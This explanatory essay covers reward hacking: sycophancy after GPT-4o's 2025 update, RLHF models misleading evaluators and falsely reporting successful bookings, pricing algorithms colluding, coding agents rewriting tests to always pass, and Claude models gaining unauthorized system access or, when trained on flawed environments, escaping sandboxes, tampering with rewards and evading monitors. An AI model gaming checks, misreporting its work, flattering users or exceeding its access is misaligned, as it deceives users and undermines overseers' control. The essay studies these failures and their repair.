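None of these papers tests its method in a deployed system. Turner and colleagues' worlds and SafeLife are simulators, so their designers could have repaired the environment instead. Laidlaw and colleagues tested on simulated diabetes patients, not real ones, using a simulator derived from one approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Their language-model test used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, and Beigi and colleagues also measured true quality with a reward function.

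The KL penalty on language models is the exception, because developers use it routinely. Laidlaw and colleagues write that it seems to work well in practice. They explain that when a model gives a single answer, limiting its actions amounts to limiting the situations it reaches, and they expect this to change as developers train models on long conversations and tool use. Even on single answers, the penalty closed only about a quarter of the gap between the proxy score and the true score in Beigi and colleagues' comparison.

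## Human judges and users: flattery and staged success

When no program can check whether an agent did its task, designers often ask people to judge its work. The reward then depends on what they see and what they like, and designers cannot rewrite either the way Sims rewrote his physics code.

### A robot hand in front of a camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without a written reward function. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on its scores. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the method assumes that a person prefers the first clip with probability

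$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. Since people make mistakes, the program also included a 10 percent chance that a rater answered at random. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was meant to learn to grasp objects. Instead, it moved its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

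The allowance for random mistakes does not help here. Suppose raters prefer the clip of the hovering hand to an honest failed grasp 80 percent of the time. If the program assumes that 10 percent of answers are random, it estimates the real preference at 83 percent, because 0.9 × 0.833 + 0.05 = 0.8. It then gives the hovering clip a total reward about 1.6 higher than the honest one. More ratings of the same pictures would only make these estimates more precise.

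Krakovna and colleagues suggest that additional feedback can correct an agent that exploits inaccuracies in the reward model. This works when the model mispredicts what its raters want. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons for the game Pong at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback during training. With the robot hand, however, the reward model could predict the raters' judgments perfectly and still be wrong, because those judgments were wrong.

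The researchers drew thick white lines in the picture so that the raters could judge depth. The raters and the way the program turned their choices into rewards stayed the same, but the reward changed because the reward model now learned from better-informed comparisons. In the terms used for the Lego brick, the researchers repaired the grader. OpenAI writes that the lines addressed "this particular problem" but gives no figures. Depth lines would not help against a trick that exploits something else the camera misses.

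### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Language models can exploit their raters' preferences as well as the limits of what raters can see. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters people or agrees with them when it should not.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, repeats Bloomberg's account of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and received them.

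OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the week of the rollback, attributed the failure to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail. OpenAI trains its chat models with a mix of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

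A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs make up a fraction $w$ of the reward, the honest answer gets $0.8 - 0.3w$ and the flattering one gets $0.5 + 0.4w$. Training favours the honest answer when $w$ is below 3/7, or about 43 percent, and the flattering one when $w$ is above it. Several small changes could together push the balance past such a point. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the actual weights.

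It is not entirely clear how new the thumbs signal was. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a collection of reactions, quotes former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, who took this to be OpenAI's first use of an additional reward based on thumbs data. But OpenAI described training its models with such feedback as part of its normal process, so the update may have used it in a new way or given it more weight. Lowe thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

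OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it ran before a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. These tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. They could not reveal flattery, just as the score in CoastRunners could not reveal that the boat was circling a lagoon. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

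The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The two posts also announced longer-term remedies:

| Remedy | Status by 2 May 2025 | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
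| New system prompt | Done, 27 April | Closest to objective repair, but without training |
| Previous version of GPT-4o | Done, from 28 April | Return to an earlier model |
| More weight on long-term user satisfaction | Announced | Objective repair |
| Training and prompts that steer away from sycophancy, guardrails for honesty | Announced | Objective repair |
| Choice of default personalities and other user controls | Announced | Objective repair, partly left to users |
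| Sycophancy tests, an opt-in trial phase, blocking launches over behaviour | Announced | None of these, since they only detect a problem |
| Notices of known limitations with each update | Announced | A weak form of environment repair |

The last row counts as environment repair only because the users are part of the environment and a warning changes what they know. OpenAI had no way to make people stop rewarding flattery. It could replace the model for everyone within about a day because it had kept the old version and ran the service itself. But it could not undo the conversations people had already had with the flattering version, and returning to the old model left open how to use thumbs data safely.

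OpenAI later repaired the objective more directly. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, notes that GPT-5's system card, the report OpenAI published with the model, describes a training reward meant to reduce sycophancy.

Such a reward may need several parts. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »*, a French article on flattering chatbots, describes a study from October 2026 that found separate internal representations for flattery, unjustified agreement and justified agreement. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each one with little effect on the others. A reward that removes compliments might therefore leave a model just as willing to agree with a false claim.

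### Experiments on human approval

OpenAI's account is the company's own explanation of a single update that changed several things at once. Two experiments published in 2024 tested more directly whether training models on approval teaches them to get approval they haven't earned.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the general name for Christiano and colleagues' method. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The reward for the story task came from reward models trained on human judgements. For programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated the quick checks people made in a pilot study.

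The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers within three minutes each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code within ten minutes each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
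|---|---|---|---|
| Story, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more correct. The people who judged the code spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the result. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote code that was harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

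Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment. The code cut each story to a few hundred words, so in roughly 87 percent of cases the model lacked the information to answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent (guessing would give 50), and they no longer found reward hacking. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy fell back to about chance but the reward hacking did not return, so some of their other changes must also have mattered. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the model on the programming task, where they found that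 about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that judges in real evaluations also have limited information. That is a fair point about raters in general, but a developer would normally give a reward model the text it needs, so the figures in the table are a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. They do show how a judge who cannot check an answer rewards a convincing one, as the raters of the robot hand did.

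Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the signal that later caused trouble at OpenAI. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and retrained it on simulated feedback over several rounds. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the feedback, except in one setting that used GPT-4o-mini.

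In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful habit and rewarded the model for encouraging it, so the model learned to do so. Both behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

For the conversations about harmful habits, Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of users reward bad advice. The model learned to give bad advice to those users and to behave properly with the rest. A small gain in reward over giving everyone honest advice was enough for training to produce this behaviour. Suppose the 2 percent approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of honest advice. Honest advice for all then earns an average of 0.98, encouragement for all earns 0.02, and giving each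 group what it approves of earns 1.

Tests of average behaviour can easily miss this. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard benchmarks of sycophancy and toxicity.

The attempted repairs had limited success. Mixing in standard safety data improved the benchmark scores but did not help much in the conversations about harmful habits, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking task, this filter stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The delivery robot in the previous section similarly switched from the flower bed to the garden path.

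The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the feedback is unrealistic. Five months later, the GPT-4o update confirmed with real users that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can push a model towards flattery, though OpenAI's posts don't show that the updated model targeted susceptible people.

### Flattery in models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still find a lot of sycophancy, but how much depends on what they ask the models. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, summarises a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. The Stanford researchers gave 11 models real requests for advice and compared the replies with human ones. People said that the person asking was in the right 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. When given about 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers most commenters had judged to be at fault, the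 models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

A study from Würzburg in Germany found a much lower rate than the Stanford study. *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, a report by the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, describes 192 questions in which someone justified manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour and asked for approval. The chatbots objected in nine out of ten cases and gave way mostly in morally grey areas. The questions described plainer wrongdoing than most requests for advice, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. The models were at least a year old by November 2026, so the study doesn't show how current ones behave.

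These studies cannot show whether sycophancy is falling, but Stanford researchers have compared models over time. According to Губайловский's Russian press report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, they found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Three weaknesses got worse, including agreeing with the user.

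In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested 14 models with 3,298 prompts, counting agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction. Adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. In 2025 OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The Meta result suggests that stored information about a user can have a broad effect, and that repairing a model's training may not be enough if the finished product adds such information later.

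### Whether people can be patched

The pessimistic view is that a developer can repair a model repeatedly, but its human judges will keep the same weaknesses. Williams and colleagues argue that all feedback is at least somewhat imperfect and open to gaming, and that better training methods would find these imperfections more effectively. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, paying evaluators for accuracy did not protect them.

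Designers control much of what happens between a person's judgement and the reward, including what raters see. The white lines on the robot's picture show that this can matter. Users also rewarded the false bookings because they could not see what had happened, so a developer could show them the booking tool's error message. Williams and colleagues did not test this, but a user who can see the error has little reason to reward a claim that the booking worked.

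Designers also choose whom they ask and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one:

| Collection | Who compared the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers choosing the more helpful answer | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
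| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers voting on a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement. On invalid moral claims, the website's voters clearly preferred answers that confirmed people's views, while the annotators in the third collection slightly preferred answers that did not. The collections also contain different questions and answers, so the instructions alone may not explain the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it does not reward agreement when people need correction. Replacing people with automated graders does not remove the problem, since a grader instructed to favor supportive answers can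 also reward agreement.

Better tools help most when raters lack information. They help much less when a user understands the answer but presses thumbs-up because they want encouragement. Designers then have to rely less on that user's approval, even though it is cheap to collect and commercially attractive. According to *Проучване*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа on an earlier version of the Stanford study, people trusted the flattering chatbots more and were more likely to return to them for advice.

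The Stanford study also casts doubt on one of OpenAI's announced remedies, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. Lee reports that 2,405 people took part in the published version, and that those who talked to a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, but still wanted to use it again. They had talked to it only once, and some might have tired of it after a few months. If they did not, a measure of long-term satisfaction would reward flattery just as the thumbs-up button did.

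## Pricing software and competition law: loopholes in institutions

Competition law in most countries forbids rival sellers to agree on prices, but it does not forbid high prices as such. If two petrol stations notice that price cuts only start price wars, and each separately decides to keep its price up, they usually have not broken the law. Economists call this tacit collusion. Authorities have been fairly lenient about it, partly because it is very hard for people to do without talking to each other. It may be easier for pricing software that learns by trial and error.

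Companies that use such software may welcome the higher prices and see no problem. Legislators wanted to protect buyers, and the rule they wrote against agreements fails to do so here. The rule is a proxy for their goal, much as the points in CoastRunners were a proxy for finishing the race. Only legislatures, regulators and courts can change it.

### Two programs that learned to keep prices up

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two simulated sellers in a market and gave each a simple learning program. Each program chose among 15 prices and could see what both sellers had charged in the previous period. It kept a table of estimates $Q(s,p)$, the long-run profit from charging price $p$ after seeing the pair of prices $s$. After every period it updated one entry:

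$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \gamma \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, $\alpha$ sets how fast new results replace old ones, and $\gamma$ is the discount, 0.95 in the main experiments. This method is called Q-learning. The programs picked prices at random at first and did so less often over time. Nobody instructed them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

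Each unit cost the seller 1, and the quantity that seller 1 sold was

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

If both sellers compete as economic theory predicts for a single encounter, they charge about 1.47 and earn about 0.223 each per period. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 from each. Calvano and colleagues measured where the programs ended up between these two points:

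$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_{\text{competition}}}{\pi_{\text{monopoly}} - \pi_{\text{competition}}}$$

$\Delta$ was between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning settings. It averaged 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. If both programs charge 1.78, the formula gives each a profit of 0.323. Cutting its price to 1.62 raises the first program's profit to 0.355 for one period. The other program then typically drops its price to about 1.54, the first ends up near that price too, and its profit falls to about 0.25, a loss more than twice as large as its earlier gain. In most cases prices climbed back within five to seven periods, and in over 95 percent of cases the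 cut was unprofitable. When the programs had no memory, and so could not punish a price cut, they priced almost competitively.

The programs therefore did what a cartel does, but in the researchers' words they "leave no trace whatever of concerted action".

### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

The obvious objection is that the programs learn slowly. In a typical setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle, which takes about eight years if prices change every five minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) partly explains the delay. A program cannot learn to collude with a rival that is still choosing prices at random, because that rival does not punish anything.

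Calvano and colleagues answer that prices started to rise long before the programs settled, and that companies could train their software in advance. Their test of advance training gave mixed results. When they paired trained programs with new partners, $\Delta$ fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

In the 2022 version of *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel saw "no immediate reason for alarm". In the version published in June 2026, they find that Q-learning can learn to collude only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals. They also object that the simulated competitors are committed to using the same algorithm.

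*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies a real market, German petrol stations, which began to use learning-based pricing software widely in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. Because adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether any one station would.

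*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two members of the team, reports that margins rose by about 15 percent on average after adoption. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent if every station had adopted, but did not rise if only some had. Better forecasting of demand would have helped a lone adopter too, so this pattern points to weaker competition. After adoption, stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but not a rival's increase.

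The exact figures deserve some caution. A draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) gave 9 and 28 percent where the summary gives 15 and almost 40, and the results depend on having identified the adopters correctly. The team also says it knows of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively.

The draft found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, which suggests that the software learned to collude. But it can't have learned the way Calvano's programs did, because a station that changed its price 20 times a day would need more than a century to make 850,000 changes. Den Boer and colleagues may therefore be right about Q-learning even if pricing software raises prices in practice.

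Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the two-seller experiment with language models instructed in plain words to maximize long-term profit. The instructions did not suggest colluding or reveal that the competitor was a machine. The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. An August 2026 revision found the same result for GPT-5.2 and for markets where the sellers used different programs.

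To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound some sessions and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about avoiding price wars was at least part of the cause. The experiment used a small artificial market and does not show that companies using language models are overcharging anyone today.

### How long the law took with RealPage

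The best-known legal case involves RealPage, a Texas company that sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters alleged that landlords used it to collude, with RealPage collecting the landlords' confidential data and returning recommendations to all of them. Competition lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. It is easier to challenge because it involves contracts and shared data, where a court can look for an agreement.

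| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Start of the period for which renters can claim |
| Late 2022 to early 2023 | Renters sue RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators |
| August 2024 | The US Justice Department and several states sue RealPage |
| September 2024 | San Francisco bans rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data |
| October 2025 | California and New York pass laws on pricing algorithms |
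| May 2026 | A federal judge approves the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage |
| October 2026 | Another federal judge approves settlements of about $360 million for renters |

The renters' law firms, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), give the exact sum as $359,925,000 and note that the defendants deny wrongdoing. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) dates the approval to 15 October, eight years after the start of the claim period and nearly four after the first suits. No court ruled on whether the landlords had broken the law, so the legal question remains open for other companies.

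The Justice Department's settlement changes RealPage's software by barring the company from using confidential, non-public information to help landlords set rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. The company did not have to admit anything. The landlord Greystar had earlier paid $7 million to a group of states and agreed not to set rents with RealPage. North Carolina's case was still running when the judge approved the federal deal.

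The power to change American competition law is therefore split among Congress, the states, some cities and the courts, and each can repair only part of it. A settlement binds only the company that signed it, and San Francisco's ban applies only within the city.

### Banning a practice or judging by purpose

The RealPage settlement and the San Francisco ban both target a specific practice, the use of competitors' non-public data, so they are fairly easy to follow and enforce. But they leave the loophole from the simulations open. Calvano's programs used only prices that any seller could see. The German petrol stations did not need non-public data either, because Germany publishes station prices to help drivers compare them. New York's law targets software that coordinates several landlords, and California's targets algorithms that two or more companies share and that use competitors' data.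 Neither law is written for two sellers who each run their own program.

Rules about prices can also miss other kinds of collusion. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market among themselves. The loophole principle applies here too, with a legislature in place of the designer.

Tax authorities have long had the same trouble with rules that name particular schemes, and many countries have added a general anti-avoidance rule. Britain's, which dates from 2013, lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement whose main purpose was a tax advantage, if entering into it could not reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action. This holds even if the arrangement obeys every specific provision. Like Ofria's final rule for his digital organisms, a general rule can apply to schemes that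 nobody had thought of when it was written.

Unlike Ofria, who could measure copying rates, a judge has to decide what is reasonable. Taxpayers cannot always tell in advance whether an arrangement will survive a legal challenge, and cases can take years. It is also hard to tell how much avoidance such a rule prevents, because nobody sees the schemes that advisers decided not to sell.

Applying this to pricing software is difficult for another reason. Documents and testimony can reveal a tax adviser's purpose, but a shopkeeper who installs a pricing program and asks for more profit may not intend to collude, and the program keeps no record of such an intention. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes the resulting legal question of who should be liable when no human formed the intent.

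Some economists would therefore have authorities judge how the software sets prices. Clark and Ershov suggest testing a program in simulated markets before a company uses it, and flagging it if it punishes price cuts. Calvano and colleagues see software as easier to investigate than human cartels, because a court can order a company to hand over its program and then test it repeatedly. A test for punishment would catch the programs they studied but might miss others, since *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes pricing strategies that contain no threats and still reach near-monopoly prices.

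With language models, a regulator would struggle to specify which instructions to forbid. Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that both asked for long-term profit. One repeated that request at the end of its opening paragraph, and the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. The set with the repeated request led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. A lawyer would have found nothing suspicious in those instructions. Daniel Glad, a senior US antitrust enforcer, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", which puts the burden on them but doesn't specify what they should check.

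Schneier argued in 2021 that societies may repair their rules too slowly to keep up with AI, because their procedures developed when the people looking for loopholes were human. A tax authority can cope with an occasional new scheme but could not cope with thousands that a computer found in an afternoon. The RealPage dates support him on the slowness of the law, but the software in that case did not discover large numbers of new loopholes, and there is little sign so far of an AI doing this to a tax code. His suggestion of checking bills with AI would help most with rules that are precise enough to simulate. Competition law might be a reasonable place to try it, since economists can already simulate markets.

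### Changing what the software pursues

Without waiting for the law, a developer could make the software's objective value future profits less, so that a price war next week no longer outweighs a gain today. Calvano and colleagues in effect tested this by lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.35. $\Delta$ fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent, and up to 12 points of that 16 could come from the limited choice of prices. At still lower values of $\gamma$, $\Delta$ rose slightly, probably because the discount factor also affects how the programs learn. Removing the programs' memory of past prices worked about as well as lowering $\gamma$.

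For language models the evidence is weaker. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, instructions that mentioned selling more at a lower price reduced prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. A developer could also constrain the margin over cost, using the adjustable penalty described earlier. Setting the limit requires knowing the competitive price, which is easy to find in a simulated market but has to be estimated by expert witnesses in a real one.

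These are results from simulations, and neither team set out to build a safer product. The commercial difficulty is probably larger than the technical one. OpenAI wanted its boat to finish the race and ChatGPT to stop flattering people, whereas a company that sells pricing software is paid to raise its customers' profits. In Calvano's market, moving from a price of 1.78 to the competitive price would cut each seller's profit by about 31 percent. Few sellers would choose software that charges the competitive price unless the law required their rivals to use it too.

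## Coding agents and their graders: repair at the scale of current training

Companies that train coding agents are in a better position to repair exploits than legislators dealing with pricing software. The companies own the environments and the graders, and they want the agent to do the work honestly. Repair is still hard because they have so many environments to maintain.

A coding agent is a language model that completes tasks by writing and running code. Developers train it with reinforcement learning on large collections of tasks that programs can grade automatically. A typical task consists of a description, some files and a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the agent's code on particular inputs and check the results. Developers can edit all of this, just as Sims could edit his simulated water. But Sims's swimmers shared one physics program, so one correction applied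 to all of them. Coding agents train in many separate environments, each with its own files, grading and mistakes, such as tests that cover too few cases or require an output format that the description never mentions. Correcting a mistake in one environment does not change the others.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, whose experimenters let small language models edit the tests, an attempt earned 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The training method, GRPO, has the model try the same problem several times and compares the attempts. If attempt $i$ earns $r_i$, its advantage is

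$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward of the attempts at that problem and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem. It cheats in two of them, which earn 3.5 each, and the other 14 compile but fail the tests and earn 0.5 each. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.99, so each cheating attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each honest one about −0.4. If the 14 honest attempts had all solved the problem, every attempt would have earned 3.5 and cheating would have had no advantage.

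### When honest work rarely pays

In roughly the first ten training steps, the models in that experiment often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still contained real checks, which the models' own code failed. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems and solved few of them. From about step 25 they rewrote the tests again, this time so that the tests always passed, and cheating soon dominated. Both models followed this pattern across five runs.

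The experimenters suspected that a shortage of honest reward drove the models back to cheating, so they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did return. They also limited how many correct solutions could affect training at each step, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner the cheating came back.

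The loophole stayed open in all of these runs. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, likewise found that including easier problems can reduce hacking. A developer can therefore reduce hacking without finding the loophole, by choosing problems that the agent can sometimes solve. But the agent learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt, because all the rewards are equal, so developers also need some problems that it usually fails.

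### Anthropic's repairs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its attempts to repair its training environments in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It found that environments that allow cheating, or that no agent could solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour in its models.

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier copy. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also collecting a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the environments so that the model would not learn these behaviors again.

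By the spring, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. Automated checks flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on each, and flaws came in faster than people could fix them. In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. The company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and returned them to use only after repairing and reviewing them again.

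Some flawed environments still got through, either because reviewers had dismissed warnings as false alarms or because the checks had missed them. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. It then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a program to monitor them. By 31 August most training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a person to review them or for a better monitor.

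This account comes from the company's own post, and press reports of the pause, such as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), rely on the same post. It does not include the total number of environments or a comparison of how often models cheated before and after the April freeze. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also pointed to its training environments as a source of its problems. It added monitors designed to alert its safety staff within 30 minutes and to pause the activity automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

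### Whether patching can keep up

Anthropic considers its investment in finding and fixing hackable environments a major reason its released models are unlikely to engage in more dangerous reward seeking. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, described at the start, also supports fixing environments, since hardening the environment removed most exploits without lowering task success.

The case against relying on patches is that people find and close loopholes by hand, while training searches for them with computing power that grows every year. Longer tasks also give an agent more possible actions, and so more possible loopholes. Anthropic's reviewers fell behind in the spring of 2026 even with automated help, which fits this argument.

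Developers can also automate the search for exploits, as the makers of MiMo-V2.6 did with their "hack agent". But such a program needs a standard for what counts as an exploit. The agent being trained gets new information about its grader from every attempt, and can make as many attempts as the developer pays for. Information about what people want comes from people, who can judge far fewer cases. As the agent improves, it will find more cases that nobody has judged.

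This limit may still be far away in practice, because many serious hacks are easy to recognize as hacks. Any reviewer would see that an agent shouldn't break into another company's computers to pass a test, so a developer who misses such a hack probably failed to look. More monitoring would help catch hacks like this, even if it works less well against subtler ones.

One proposal would let the agent stop and report that a task is impossible, with evidence that is easy to check, such as the name of a missing file. A separate grader would check the claim, and if it was right, the developers would withdraw or fix the task. This would remove the pressure to cheat and help the developers find their own mistakes.

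An agent that earned reward for appealing would of course appeal all the time. The proposal therefore requires it to state the probability $p$ that its appeal will succeed, and charges it

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent whose appeal has a 20 percent chance expects to pay 0.16 if it admits this, since 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If it claims 90 percent, it expects to pay 0.65. Honest estimates are always cheapest on average. But an agent that never appeals pays nothing, so developers would also have to include some tasks that they know are impossible and penalize the agent for not reporting them.

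Nobody appears to have tested the whole scheme in training. Anthropic addresses part of the same problem in its advice to outside organisations that test its models. It recommends confirming that every challenge is solvable in principle, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it, some of which may go beyond the limits of the test.

### A model trained on flawed environments

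To see what its models might be like without these repairs, Anthropic trained a large Opus-class model on 80 of its own environments that models had exploited in real training runs or reviewers had found to be hackable. It then put the trained model into simulated situations, some based on the summer's security incidents. Another language model made up the results of the trained model's actions, so the trained model could not damage anything real.

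The trained model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated systems, both the company's and other people's. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and to give advice on making biological weapons if a grader would reward it. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task.

Anthropic also ran the simulated security incidents on several of its released models and on the same model before the extra training, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is the most informative, because the main difference was the training on flawed environments. The company concluded that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take long sequences of harmful actions to complete a task.

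All 80 environments in the experiment were included because they were flawed, so the results don't show how much harm a few flawed ones do when they get through review in ordinary training. Anthropic also does not believe that cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour, or of its own incidents.

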